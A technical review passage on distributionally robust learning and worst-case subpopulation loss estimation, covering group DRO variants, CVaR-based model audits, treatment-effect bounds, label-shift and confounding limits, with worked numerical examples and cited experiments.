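Group assignments are often uncertain even when the groups themselves are right. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, replace them with probabilities. If πᵢ_g is the estimated probability that case i belongs to group g, and m_g = Σᵢ πᵢ_g is the group's estimated size, their objective is

minimize over θ, maximize over g: (1/m_g) Σᵢ πᵢ_g ℓᵢ + C/√m_g.

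The last term is larger for small groups, where the training loss is more likely to be too low. A photograph whose background is probably land but might be water could count 0.6 towards the land group and 0.4 towards the water group. If the probabilities are correct given both the input and the label, the weighted average converges to the group's true average loss. Assigning each case entirely to its most probable group can bias the average, because some cases end up in the wrong group. Ghosal and Li estimate the attribute's probability from the input alone, which is enough only if the label adds no information about the attribute.

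They tested the method on two standard image datasets. Waterbirds combines photographs of birds with land or water backgrounds, and only 56 of its 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. The CelebA task is to recognize blond hair, and blond men make up 1,387 of 162,770 training images. The table gives accuracy on the worst group in percent:

| Training method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA |
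|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 63.2 | 47.2 |
| CVaR of individual losses | Validation set | 75.9 | 64.4 |
| Inferred groups, most probable group only | Validation set | 88.0 | 88.6 |
| Inferred groups, probabilities | Validation set | 91.0 | 90.0 |
| True groups | Training and validation sets | 90.7 | 88.7 |

Using group probabilities instead of assigning each case to one group raised accuracy by 3.0 and 1.4 points on the two datasets. The results matched those from training with the true groups, within the margins of error. With labels for only 5% of the validation set, accuracy was still about 89% on both datasets. The probabilities come from a classifier trained on the labeled cases, so these results depend on knowing which attribute matters. They are not evidence that the method would find a group like the undrained patients before anyone had considered drains.

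When only some cases have group labels, a more cautious option is to assume the worst plausible group assignment for the rest. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) minimizes the loss under that assignment. If the plausible assignments include the true one, this loss is an upper bound on the true worst-group loss. The bound can be loose because the worst assignment tends to put high-loss cases in the same group even when they don't belong together.

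*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also trains without group labels. It splits the training cases in half by how clearly the network's features match the correct class, and penalizes differences between the halves. It then uses a validation set with group labels to refit the last layer and select a model. Average worst-group accuracy was 87.0%, compared with 83.9% for the best earlier method that used the same labels. The paper's theoretical bound applies to the true groups only if each one resembles one of the halves. A distinctive group with 1% of the data can't resemble either half, because it makes up at most 2% of each.

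### Shifts within groups and outliers

A small group's training cases may not represent its future members. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, let the groups change as well as their proportions:

{Σ_g β_g Q_g : W_∞(Q_g, P_g) ≤ ε/√n_g for every g},

where the β_g are any proportions. The limit on W_∞ means that no case in group g may move further than ε/√n_g. Jo and colleagues measure distance in the network's features, and each case keeps its label. A group of 100 cases may move ten times as far as a group of 10,000. The method needs a group label for every training case.

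Tests of the new method changed the minority group between training and testing. In CelebA, none of the blond men wore glasses in the training data, and all of them did in the test data. Worst-group accuracy was 59.8% for Group DRO and 72.1% for the new method. In Waterbirds, where the minority changed from waterfowl to seabirds, the gain was only 2 points. On the original datasets, it was at most 1.1 points. The extra protection therefore matters mainly when the minority group changes, and these tests changed the group that the method allows to shift most.

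A method that emphasizes high losses also emphasizes outliers, such as corrupted records. *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) presents a method that addresses this without group labels or inferred groups. For ordinary losses, the method drops the fraction ε of cases with the highest losses and then averages the worst fraction α of the rest. If the ten numbers from the earlier example are losses, dropping the 11 lowers the CVaR at α = 0.2 from 9.5 to 6.7. The standard loss for survival models isn't a sum of separate losses, because it compares each patient who dies with everyone still at risk. For these models, the method instead gradually adjusts two sets of weights during training, one to exclude outliers and one to emphasize the worst remaining cases.

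In the experiments, 2% of the training patients had corrupted survival times, and linear models were scored on how well they ranked patients by risk in the worst of four groups, where 0.5 is chance. On breast cancer data, a standard model scored 0.50, DRO without trimming 0.57 and the new method 0.61. On a second dataset, the scores were 0.62, 0.63 and 0.63 respectively, and the new method's predicted survival probabilities were less accurate than the standard model's. Trimming also puts minorities at risk, because the method discards a real group if it makes up less than ε of the data and has the highest losses.

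### Comparisons with ordinary training

A large clinical study found little benefit from group methods even when the groups were known. In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021) compared ERM on all the data with separate models for each group, balanced sampling, and five versions of DRO. They tested five prediction tasks, such as death in hospital, on three databases of patient records, the largest covering 212,140 patients, and defined groups by age, sex, or race and ethnicity. No approach consistently beat ERM on all the data. When predicting hospital deaths, DRO's only improvement was slightly better calibration for patients aged 75 to 90, and DRO over age groups made predictions worse for younger patients.

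Unavoidable noise probably explains part of this. About 4.1% of patients aged 75 to 90 died in hospital, compared with 0.6% of those aged 30 to 45. A model that predicted only these base rates would have a log loss of 0.17 for the older group and 0.04 for the younger one. Training against the highest loss therefore concentrates on the noisiest group, here the oldest patients, as it did with the blurred films. The version of DRO that subtracted such a baseline did the least damage, which fits Oren and colleagues' results with topics. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that helping these groups further may require more data or less noisy prediction problems.

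Group methods do better when the training data contain a shortcut that fails for a minority, as in Waterbirds. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) reports that, on census data with a shift in education, worst-group accuracy was 8% for ERM and 56% for group DRO with known groups. Simple resampling is also competitive with these methods. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) describes it as an effective baseline and cites work in which making group sizes exactly equal was not the best choice.

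The most encouraging recent results without any group labels come from the cluster-based version of Kim and colleagues' method for pretrained tabular networks. It forms its clusters within each class. Across five benchmarks, it raised average worst-group accuracy from 47.9% to 72.6%, compared with 62.9% for the clustering method of Sohoni and colleagues. Ordinary fine-tuning of the same few parameters gave 47.3%, so the gain came from the robust objective. Some of the gain may reflect more weight on the rarer class, because each cluster and each test group contains only one class.

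On income data from three US states, the average gain was smaller, from 66.8% to 71.1%. In Massachusetts, worst-group accuracy fell from 77.0% with the unadapted network to 70.9%, a loss that someone without group labels could not have detected directly.

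## Measuring the worst-case subpopulation loss of a finished model

A model can fail a group that nobody has labeled, even after robust training. Li and colleagues look for such failures in finished models. Their procedure uses only the model's loss on each held-out case and that case's core attributes Z, so it works for models of any size, trained by any method.

### The procedure

1. Hold out data that played no part in training, and compute the model's loss ℓᵢ on each case.
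2. Choose Z and the minimum proportion α.
3. Divide the n held-out cases into K folds and reserve one of them.
4. On the other folds, fit a least-squares regression that predicts the loss from Z. Its prediction μ̂(z) is an estimate of the conditional risk.
5. On the same folds, find the (1−α)-quantile q̂ of the predictions. Set h(z) = 1 where μ̂(z) ≥ q̂ and h(z) = 0 elsewhere, so that h marks the estimated worst subpopulation.
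6. On the m cases in the reserved fold, compute the CVaR of the predictions and add a correction:

   inf over η of { η + (1/(αm)) Σᵢ (μ̂(zᵢ) − η)₊ } + (1/(αm)) Σᵢ h(zᵢ)(ℓᵢ − μ̂(zᵢ))

7. Reserve each fold in turn and average the K results.
8. Form a 95% confidence interval by adding and subtracting 1.96 σ̂/√n, where σ̂² is the variance of (μ̂(Z) − q̂)₊ plus the variance of h(Z)(ℓ − μ̂(Z)), both divided by α².

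The first part of the formula in step 6 is the plug-in estimate, which treats the regression's predictions as if they were the true conditional risks. The second part corrects this estimate by measuring how far the predictions are from the recorded losses in the estimated worst subpopulation. The analyst can use any regression method and can choose one by cross-validation. Reserving a fold matters because a flexible regression fits its own training cases too closely, so a correction computed on those cases would be too small.

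### What the correction repairs

Model 1 from the earlier comparison errs on 25% of group A and 40% of group B, and B makes up a fifth of the population. Suppose the regression correctly predicts 0.25 for A but predicts only 0.30 for B. With α = 0.2, group B is the fifth of the population with the highest predicted loss, so the plug-in estimate is 0.30. The held-out losses in B average 0.40, 0.10 above the prediction. The correction is therefore (0.2 × 0.10)/0.2 = 0.10, and the corrected estimate is 0.40, the true value.

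The predictions cancel whenever the selected cases make up exactly a fraction α of the reserved fold, and the corrected estimate is then the average recorded loss among those cases. The regression affects this estimate only by determining which cases are selected, so errors in the predicted loss levels don't change it as long as the ranking is right.

The correction cannot fix a wrong ranking because it uses only the selected cases. If the regression predicted 0.30 for A and 0.25 for B, it would select its worst fifth entirely from A. The plug-in estimate would be 0.30 and the corrected one 0.25, which is below even the average error of 0.28.

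Apart from sampling noise, such mistakes can only lower the corrected estimate, because the selected cases form one subpopulation of proportion α, and its expected loss cannot exceed that of the worst one. *Treatment Effect Risk* reports a similar property for its estimates of how much a policy harms the people it affects worst. Those estimates remain valid as bounds even when the regression is wrong, so evidence of harm still holds. In a model audit, a high estimate is good evidence that some subpopulation fares badly, but a low estimate may only mean that the regression failed to find it. Trying several regressions is a sensible check, although the highest of many estimates will be partly noise.

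Ties in the predicted loss cause a separate problem. Suppose the regression predicts 0.20 for A and 0.30 for B, and α = 0.5. The cutoff is then 0.20, and the rule μ̂(z) ≥ q̂ selects everyone instead of half the population. The plug-in estimate is 0.24 and the correction is 0.12, so the total is 0.36, but the true value is 0.31. Selecting all of B and a random three-eighths of A gives a correction of 0.07 and the correct total of 0.31. Regressions based on decision trees can produce such ties because they predict the same loss for many cases.

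### How precise the estimate is

Li and colleagues prove a central limit result. As n grows, √n times the error of the corrected estimate approaches a normal distribution with mean zero, even if the regression itself learns more slowly than 1/√n. Three conditions matter most:

- The regression's largest error at any value of Z must shrink faster than n^(−1/3), and so must the error in the cutoff q̂.
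- The conditional risk must have a positive density at the cutoff, which rules out ties there.
- The variance of the loss at a given Z must have an upper limit.

The first condition is hard to satisfy when Z has many dimensions. By the standard rates for nonparametric regression, it generally requires the conditional risk to have more bounded derivatives than Z has dimensions, or some simpler structure that the regression can use. This is plausible when Z consists of age and region, but hard to defend when Z is a photograph.

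When the conditions hold, an estimate of the average loss in a tail is moderately less precise than an estimate of the overall average. Suppose conditional error rates are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, so that the worst fifth has an average error rate of 0.45. With 10,000 held-out cases, the 95% interval for the worst fifth is about ±2.2 percentage points, compared with ±0.8 points for the overall average. The worst-fifth estimate is nearly as precise as a plain average over 2,000 cases, the number in the worst fifth.

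For losses between 0 and B, Li and colleagues also bound the error at a finite sample size. With high probability, the estimate from one fold is within

(2/α) ( √D + ‖μ̄ − μ‖ + C·B (2K log(2/δ)/n)^(1/4) )

of the truth. Here μ̄ is the best regression in the chosen class, D is the amount by which the fitted regression's squared error on the reserved fold exceeds that of μ̄ (or zero if it doesn't), C is a constant, and δ sets the probability of failure. The dimension of Z does not appear, so the bound can apply even when the regression is a deep network. But Z still affects how small D can be.

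The bound is too loose to serve as a margin of error. At α = 0.2, an excess squared error of 0.0004 contributes 0.2. The analyst doesn't know μ̄ either, and can only replace its squared error with the lowest that any regression in the class could reach on the fold. A class flexible enough to fit every recorded loss could reach zero, and D then includes all the label noise. With an error rate of 25% everywhere, this noise alone adds 4.3 to a bound on a number between 0 and 1. The result is more useful for showing that the accuracy depends on out-of-sample regression error divided by α.

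In one of the paper's simulations, the labels of a rare group, 5% of the population, follow the opposite rule from everyone else's. As the sample grew from 1,000 to 256,000, the estimate approached the true worst-case loss of 0.647. Judging by the notation, though, this was the plug-in estimate, so the simulation doesn't show how much the correction helps.

### The smallest subpopulation that meets a target

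For a tolerable loss c, Li and colleagues define the certificate of robustness mentioned earlier as

α* = inf{ α : W_α ≤ c }.

Every subpopulation with a proportion above α* has an expected loss of at most c, so a smaller α* is better. For Model 1, W_α is 0.25 + 0.03/α when α is at least 0.2, and 0.40 when α is smaller. If the tolerated error c is 0.35, Model 1 has α* = 0.3. Model 2 has a 30% error rate in both groups, so its error is below 0.35 on every mix of them and α* = 0. The ranking reverses if c is 0.29, because Model 1 then has α* = 0.75, while Model 2 exceeds the tolerated error even on the whole population.

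W_α never increases with α, so bisection finds α* quickly. The estimator that Li and colleagues analyze uses the plug-in curve without the correction, which can be dangerous. With the regression that predicts 0.25 for A and 0.30 for B, the plug-in curve never exceeds 0.30. At a tolerance of 0.35, the estimate of α* is therefore 0, and Model 1 wrongly appears to meet the tolerance on every subpopulation. Using the corrected estimate at each α gives an α* of 0.3.

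The accuracy of α* also depends on how steep the curve is. If the estimate of W_α is off by at most u/α, the relative error in α* is at most u divided by the average of (μ̂(Z) − q)₊, where q is the cutoff. For Model 1 with an accurate regression, that average is 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03. If the curve is off by at most 0.01 at α = 0.3, then u = 0.003 and α* is accurate to within about 10%. Where the curve is nearly flat, the same error could move α* much further.

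### Warfarin doses and satellite images

Li and colleagues compared linear regression, ridge regression, random forests and boosted trees on data from 4,788 warfarin patients, with all the inputs as Z. The loss was the squared error in predicting the square root of the dose. Earlier work had found that linear regression did as well on average as more complicated models. Li and colleagues found that its worst-case loss also stayed close to theirs for every α down to 5%, which supports using the simplest model.

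However, all four models did badly on the worst 5% of patients, where the loss was as much as six times the average, so the typical error was about 2.4 times as large. The four curves are similar, which may mean that these patients' doses are hard to predict from the recorded inputs. The models may instead share a flaw, and the audit cannot distinguish between these explanations because the conditional risk includes label noise.

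The satellite study tested whether the estimate could identify the model that would do best on future data. Three of the four models were pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. These were DPN-68 and two versions of DenseNet, one with ordinary training (ERM) and the other with a penalty meant to make its features work equally well across domains (IRM). The fourth, CLIP WiSE-FT, averages the weights of a network trained on 400 million image-text pairs and a version of it fine-tuned on satellite images. Li and colleagues evaluated the models on images taken up to 2013 and then checked them on 22,108 images from 2016 to 2018.

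| Model | Accuracy to 2013 | Loss to 2013 | Later accuracy | Later accuracy, Africa | Later loss, Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 0.61 | 2.78 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 3.08 |
| DenseNet, ERM | 0.61 | 2.78 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 5.41 |
| DenseNet, IRM | 0.59 | 2.44 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 4.46 |
| DPN-68 | 0.61 | 2.75 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 5.61 |

The models had nearly the same accuracy on the earlier images, and DenseNet with IRM did better on average loss. But CLIP WiSE-FT had a much lower worst-case loss over subpopulations defined by the images' metadata, and the gap widened as α fell. CLIP WiSE-FT then did best on the later images, especially in Africa. Two further comparisons, each between models with nearly equal accuracy and average loss, gave the same result. The loss on the worst tenth was 3.47 for a CLIP model against 5.05 for a ResNet-18, and 3.54 for another CLIP model against 6.07 for a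 VGG-11. Both CLIP models were also more accurate on the later images.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. CLIP WiSE-FT originally had an average loss of 1.6, far below the other models. Li and colleagues rescaled its confidence until its average loss matched the worst of them, to test whether the worst-case estimate would still identify it. Without the rescaling, selecting by average loss would have given the same model. The rescaling probably also made the predictions less confident, since the loss in Africa was only 0.3 above the earlier average while accuracy was 23 points lower. Less confident predictions have fewer extreme losses, so part of the gap in worst-case loss may come from the rescaling. The accuracies are a cleaner comparison, and a CLIP model was on the winning side of every comparison.

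Li and colleagues also found that the regressions tended to underestimate conditional risk in the tail, where losses are highest, and more so for DenseNet than for CLIP WiSE-FT. They point out that this makes their ranking of the two models conservative, but it is less reassuring for an analyst who needs the worst-case loss itself. The error bars in both studies show variation over 50 random seeds and leave out most of the sampling uncertainty that step 8 measures.

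### Worst-case treatment effects

The correction comes from research on whether the findings of a study hold for other populations. Jeong and Namkoong (2020), in *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations*, replace the conditional risk with the average effect of a treatment on people with the same covariates X. If the treatment is meant to lower the outcome, the worst-case treatment effect is

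sup over Q_X of E_{X∼Q_X}[ E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X] ],

where Y(1) and Y(0) are a person's outcomes with and without treatment, and Q_X ranges over subpopulations of proportion at least α.

A small average benefit can turn into harm when a small part of the population is excluded. Suppose average effects across covariates follow a normal distribution with mean −0.1 and standard deviation 1, where negative effects are beneficial. The worst-case effect at α = 0.9 is then about +0.10 (Jeong and Namkoong give 0.184). Removing just the 5% of people whom the treatment helps most reverses the sign. Jeong and Namkoong recommend reporting the α at which the effect crosses zero, the counterpart of α* for a model.

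Estimation is harder than for a model's loss because each person reveals only one of the two outcomes. The correction therefore divides each person's residual by the probability of the treatment that the person received:

(h(X)/α) · [ (T/e(X)) (Y − μ₁(X)) − ((1−T)/(1−e(X))) (Y − μ₀(X)) ]

T is 1 for treated people and 0 for others, e(X) is the probability of treatment, and μ₁ and μ₀ are regressions for the two outcomes. If a quarter of similar people get the treatment, each treated person's residual is multiplied by four. The method requires that everyone could have received either option and that no unrecorded factor affects both treatment and outcome. A randomized trial guarantees both, but researchers have to assume them in an observational study. Under these requirements and some technical conditions, no regular estimator has a smaller variance in large samples.

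Jeong and Namkoong applied it to the effect of Medicaid, the US public health insurance program for people with low incomes, on doctor visits. In survey data from 2009, the estimated effect for Hispanic citizens changed sign depending on whether they had a professional degree. The make-up of the low-income population had changed considerably by 2013 and 2018, and the effects observed in 2009 no longer held.

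### Shifts in one attribute while others stay fixed

Subbaswamy and colleagues use a similar correction for sets in which an attribute W may shift given S, while S keeps its distribution. On the training folds, the analyst fits a regression μ̂(W, S) for the loss, then a quantile regression η̂(S) that estimates the cutoff at each value of S, which is the (1−α)-quantile of μ̂(W, S) given S. The estimate is the average over the reserved cases of

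η̂(S) + (1/α) [ (μ̂(W, S) − η̂(S))₊ + h·(ℓ − μ̂(W, S)) ],

where h is 1 if μ̂(W, S) is at least η̂(S) and 0 otherwise.

If W is a yes-or-no variable, such as whether a doctor ordered a test, μ̂ takes only two values at each value of S, so ties are unavoidable. Subbaswamy and colleagues broke them by adding a random number between 0 and ε to each prediction. This changes the worst-case loss by at most ε, and they used ε = 0.00001.

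They applied this to the sepsis model described earlier, using data from 278,947 emergency visits and keeping 10,000 for evaluation. They compared an ordinary random forest with one trained to ignore changes in test ordering. The forest trained to ignore these changes was significantly more accurate on the worst subpopulations when α was 0.1 or less. Even on its own worst subpopulations, the ordinary forest beat qSOFA, a simple bedside score for sepsis risk, at every α. As α fell, test orders and sepsis were less correlated in those subpopulations. The ordinary forest is therefore likely to do worse at hospitals that test widely than at hospitals that test mostly patients who look septic, although doubling the rate of testing reduced its accuracy only slightly.

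Accuracy is a poor measure here. Only 2.1% of the patients had sepsis, so a model that never diagnosed it would be right 97.9% of the time. Because the set keeps the share of septic patients fixed, that remains true in every subpopulation it contains. The worst tenth of the evaluation data has about 21 septic patients, and missing all of them would lower accuracy by only two points. A loss that counts missed cases more heavily would make the audit more useful.

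### Whether the estimator needs a second correction

Li and colleagues argue that this estimator is not debiased, meaning that small errors in the fitted quantities still affect it to first order. Their method computes the best cutoff on each reserved fold, whereas Subbaswamy and colleagues use a cutoff estimated on the training folds. Li and colleagues think an error in that estimated cutoff needs its own correction. They also object that the proof cites Danskin's theorem, which concerns the derivative of an optimized value, for an expression that contains no optimization.

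The first objection fails when the cutoff is close to correct. The true quantile minimizes the dual formula for CVaR, so the formula's slope there is zero if there are no ties. The same holds separately at each value of S, and the appendix by Subbaswamy and colleagues contains this calculation. Suppose again that conditional risks are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 and α = 0.2, so the true cutoff is 0.40:

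| Cutoff used | Value | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.4500 | 0 |
| 0.41 | 0.4505 | 0.0005 |
| 0.45 | 0.4625 | 0.0125 |

Multiplying the error in the cutoff by 5 multiplies the error in the value by 25, as expected for an error with no first-order term.

Combined errors in the regression and the cutoff behave the same way. If each error is at most ε, a case can fall on the wrong side of the cutoff only if its true conditional risk is within 2ε of the true cutoff. If the density of the conditional risk is bounded there, these cases are a share of order ε, and each contributes an error of order ε. The total error is of order ε²/α, which is negligible next to 1/√n if ε shrinks faster than n^(−1/4). The n^(−1/3) condition in both papers guarantees this. So with a single cutoff, the two estimators agree to first order.

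That settles the claim about the missing correction, but not whether every step of the published proof is right. The standard theorem on debiased estimation requires a second derivative that does not exist here, which Subbaswamy and colleagues acknowledge, and they substitute their own argument. Estimation is also difficult in practice when S contains several variables, because the quantile regression must estimate the cutoff accurately at every value of S, and the vanishing slope gives little protection against large errors. Li and colleagues' estimator is not a substitute because it does not hold the distribution of S fixed.

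### Limiting the shift with a few parameters

A subpopulation of proportion α can also represent a change that would never happen. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) gives an example with laboratory tests. If doctors test at least 20% of healthy patients and leave at least 20% of sick patients untested, a conditional set with α = 0.2 includes a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones.

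Their alternative is to describe the shift with a small number of parameters. For test orders O, age A and disease status Y, they change the log-odds of a test by δ₀ for healthy patients and δ₁ for sick ones:

P_δ(O = 1 | A, Y) = σ( η(A, Y) + δ₀(1 − Y) + δ₁Y ),

where σ turns log-odds into probabilities and η(A, Y) is the original log-odds, which can be any function. Suppose that doctors test 20% of healthy patients and 80% of sick ones. If neither parameter can exceed 1 in size, the most extreme reversal moves these rates to about 40% and 60%. Several distributions can shift at once, for example the patients' ages as well as test ordering. Like the sepsis example, this shift depends on the label, so it is not an input-only set, but the same method can describe shifts in inputs alone.

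The analyst can estimate the loss at a given δ by reweighting the data, but the estimate is very noisy when some weights are large, and it may have many local maxima as δ varies, which makes the worst δ hard to find. Thams and colleagues instead approximate the loss by a quadratic function of δ around zero. For a uniform change in log-odds, the slope at zero is the average covariance between the loss and test ordering among patients with the same age and disease status. Existing solvers can efficiently maximize such a quadratic within a ball. In a task that classified gender from images, this approach found more damaging shifts than reweighting did, took far less time, and gave more reliable estimates of accuracy.

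The approximation is good only for small shifts. The analyst must also decide in advance which variables change and how, so this method suits known concerns such as a new testing policy. The main reason to use the procedure of Li and colleagues instead is that it can find a subpopulation nobody has thought of, which this method cannot.

### When past decisions determine which labels exist

All these estimates become unreliable if the cases with labels differ from those without. For example, a hospital may not learn of complications in patients who later go elsewhere for care. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) shows how badly this can mislead an audit. Suppose only a quarter of cases have labels, half of them 0 and half 1, and nothing distinguishes the inputs. A model that always predicts 0 and one that always predicts 1 have the same error rate on the labeled cases. If all the hidden labels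 are 0, the CVaR of the 0-1 loss at α = 0.5 is 0.25 for the first model and 1 for the second. If they are all 1, the values are reversed.

Mansouri limits how different the hidden labels can be. For a chosen Γ ≥ 1, the odds of label 1 among hidden cases must be between 1/Γ and Γ times the odds among observed cases with the same inputs. For example, if half of the observed labels are 1 and Γ = 2, between a third and two thirds of the hidden labels must be 1. The CVaR is highest when the label with the larger loss is as common among hidden cases as this limit allows, and lowest when that label is as rare as the limit allows. Every value in between is also possible, so more data of the same kind cannot narrow the range. The confidence intervals also account for sampling error, which makes them wider than this range.

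This analysis concerns the joint value J_α, but the same reasoning applies to an input-only set. Suppose half the cases in group B have labels, the model errs on 40% of those, and the odds of an error among the unlabeled cases are within a factor of Γ = 2 of the odds among the labeled ones. The error rate among the unlabeled cases is then between 25% and 57%, so B's overall rate is between about 33% and 49%. If group A is fully labeled and has an error rate of 25%, the worst-case loss at α = 0.2 is in the same range as B's overall rate. The procedure of Li and colleagues, applied only to the labeled cases in B, would give an estimate of 40% with a confidence interval that doesn't account for this range.

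Only further labels or a stronger assumption can narrow the range, and some labels narrow it much more than others. Mansouri ranks hidden cases for recovery by multiplying how uncertain the label is under Γ by how much it would change the loss above the cutoff, then dividing by the cost of recovering the label. If both possible labels would leave the loss below the cutoff, recovering the label has no value. In an experiment that hid the outcomes of loans with known repayment, recovering about 16% of the hidden labels in this order removed a median of 61% of the estimated ambiguity at a fixed cutoff, compared with 16% when the labels were chosen at random. The data cannot determine Γ, so the analyst has to justify it from knowledge of how the labels went missing.

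## Checking whether labels given inputs stay fixed

A guarantee that assumes only the inputs shift can fail for a large group of people when an unrecorded trait affects the label and is more common in that group than in the training population.

Suppose a model predicts which patients will return to hospital within a month. The records divide patients into two equally common types, A and B, but omit whether a patient lives alone, as one in five patients of each type does. The model has these error rates:

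| | Lives with others | Lives alone | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 5% | 45% | 13% |
| Type B | 10% | 60% | 20% |

With α = 0.2, the worst subpopulation of inputs contains only type B, so the input-only value is 0.20. Suppose a clinic sees only patients who live alone, half of them of each type, and the model errs on 52.5% of them. These patients make up a fifth of the training population, but the input-only set does not cover them, because it includes only distributions in which return rates within each type stay the same. Comparing the clinic's inputs with the training inputs would not reveal the problem, because both are half A and half B. The joint set does cover the clinic, but its value is 0.165/0.2 = 0.825, far above the clinic's error rate of 0.525.

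### Limiting the effect of an unrecorded variable

Duchi and colleagues propose an uncertainty set between these two. Let C be the unrecorded variable, and let μ(X, C) be the expected loss given both the inputs and C. The aim is to protect every subpopulation of proportion α or more that the inputs and C define together. The worst-case loss is then the CVaR of μ(X, C), which is 0.525 in the example. Since C is missing from the data, the analyst has to assume a limit on its effect. The data are at most δ-confounded if

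|μ(X, C) − μ(X)| ≤ δ

with probability 1. In the example δ is 0.40, because living alone raises the error rate for type B from 20% to 60%.

The loss of any subpopulation defined by X and C exceeds the average of μ(X) over its inputs by at most δ. That average is at most the input-only value I_α, so the loss is at most I_α + δ, which is 0.60 here.

Adding the same δ to every model's value would not change which model has the lowest one, so Duchi and colleagues build δ into the training objective. With p = 2, the penalty for moving loss between training cases becomes

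(1/(εn²)) Σᵢ Σⱼ (L‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ + 2δ) Bᵢⱼ.

Moving loss between two cases with identical inputs carries no penalty without δ, but with δ every move carries a fixed penalty, so the optimizer removes only part of the difference between their losses. The factor of 2 arises because the worst-case weights now have a second part, which depends on C and lies between −δ/ε and δ/ε. Two cases with the same input can therefore differ in weight by up to 2δ/ε.

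When δ = 0, this is the input-only method. As δ grows, B goes to 0 and the method becomes joint DRO. This limit also makes sense in the population, because if C could be the label itself, X and C would define the same subpopulations as the joint set. Duchi and colleagues prove that their estimate is an upper bound, up to sampling error, but they don't prove that the bound is tight.

Duchi and colleagues adapted the toy regression for a simulation. The 15% of inputs below zero still have the label |x|. For the others, an unrecorded variable C, which takes a few values between −1 and 1, replaces the normal noise. They trained models with α = 0.1 and several values of δ, then measured the loss on the worst 5% of inputs with C fixed at the same value for every input. Roughly as expected, larger values of δ worked better when C had a larger effect, and joint DRO and ERM did worse.

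This result gives the method limited support. X and C together determine the label in this simulation, so the worst-case loss over subpopulations defined by both equals the joint value. Joint DRO with p = 1 therefore minimized the stated objective directly. It did worse on a different measure, which fixes C and so involves groups that can be as small as 1% of the training population. The result shows that a setting between the two extremes can help, but not that the best δ matches the true amount of confounding.

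### Who can know δ

The training data cannot determine δ, because they do not contain C. An analyst can get a sense of scale by hiding a recorded variable and measuring how much the conditional risk depends on it when the other inputs are fixed. If hiding age changes the conditional risk by up to 0.1, then δ = 0.1 allows for an unrecorded variable about as important as age. The analyst must still judge whether such a variable exists.

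Labels from an actual subpopulation give a lower limit on δ, because the group's average loss cannot differ from the average of μ(X) over its inputs by more than δ. At the clinic the difference is 0.525 − 0.165 = 0.36, so δ is at least 0.36. Such labels cannot give an upper limit, since another group may differ more.

It is often more useful to ask how large δ would have to be to change a decision. If the tolerable error rate is 0.35 and the input-only value is 0.20, the simple bound meets the target for any δ up to 0.15. A doctor who knows the patients may be able to judge whether a missing variable could matter that much. But δ is a maximum over all inputs and all values of C, so one rare, extreme case can make it large. δ also depends on the model, so a value used in training has to hold for every model under consideration.

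### Bounding the change in label probabilities

Sahoo, Lei and Wager (2022), in *Learning from a Biased Sample*, limit the change in the labels themselves. They start from the way a sample comes about. People who answer an online health survey may differ from the general population in age and region, which the survey records, and in psychological traits, which it doesn't. Let S = 1 for people who enter the sample. The assumption is that

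1/Γ ≤ P(S = 1 | X, Y) / P(S = 1 | X) ≤ Γ

under the target distribution, for some Γ ≥ 1. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each label at a given input can then differ between the sample and the target by a factor of at most Γ. The recorded inputs can affect selection much more strongly. With Γ = 1, only the input distribution can change.

At a given input, the worst-case expected loss is

(1/Γ) × (mean loss) + (1 − 1/Γ) × CVaR_{1/(Γ+1)}(loss),

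where the mean and the CVaR are over the labels at that input. Every label keeps at least 1/Γ of its weight, and the rest goes to the labels with the highest losses. With Γ = 2, this is the average of the mean loss and the mean over the worst third of labels. Sahoo and colleagues train one neural network for the predictions and another for the CVaR cutoff at each input. If the model is flexible enough to minimize the worst case at every input separately, the solution does not depend on the target's input distribution.

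A small example shows how this differs from a joint set. The input is 1 in three quarters of cases and 0 in the rest. The label is +10 or −10 when the input is 1, and +4 or −4 when it is 0. In both cases the positive label has probability 2/3. Sahoo and colleagues' formulas give these predictions for squared error:

| Method | Prediction at input 0 | Prediction at input 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 1.33 | 3.33 |
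| Bounded label change, Γ = 1.25 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| Joint set, Γ = 1.25 | 1.33 | 2.19 |
| Bounded label change, Γ = 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint set, Γ = 1.5 | 1.33 | 1.00 |

Biased selection could have made positive labels too common at either input, so a cautious method should move both predictions towards zero. But the joint set puts its extra weight on input 1, where errors are larger, and never changes the prediction at input 0. At Γ = 1.5, it reverses the order of the two predictions. In tests on health surveys and on hospital stays with simulated shifts, Sahoo and colleagues found that the conditional version gave better trade-offs between training and target accuracy.

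Choosing Γ raises the same difficulty as choosing δ. Living alone multiplies type A's error rate by about 3.5, so covering the clinic requires Γ of about 3.5. That value also allows an error rate of 70% for type B, although the actual rate is 60%. A bound on ratios allows less absolute change where errors are rare than where they are common, whereas δ allows the same absolute change everywhere.

### Mixing the relations found in several sources

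Data from several hospitals can show directly how much labels vary at the same input. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss*, assume labeled data from L sources and unlabeled inputs from the target. Their uncertainty set keeps the target's input distribution Q_X and allows any mixture of the sources' label distributions:

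{(Q_X, T_{Y|X}) : T_{Y|X} = Σ_l γ_l P^{(l)}_{Y|X}, with γ_l ≥ 0 and Σ_l γ_l = 1}.

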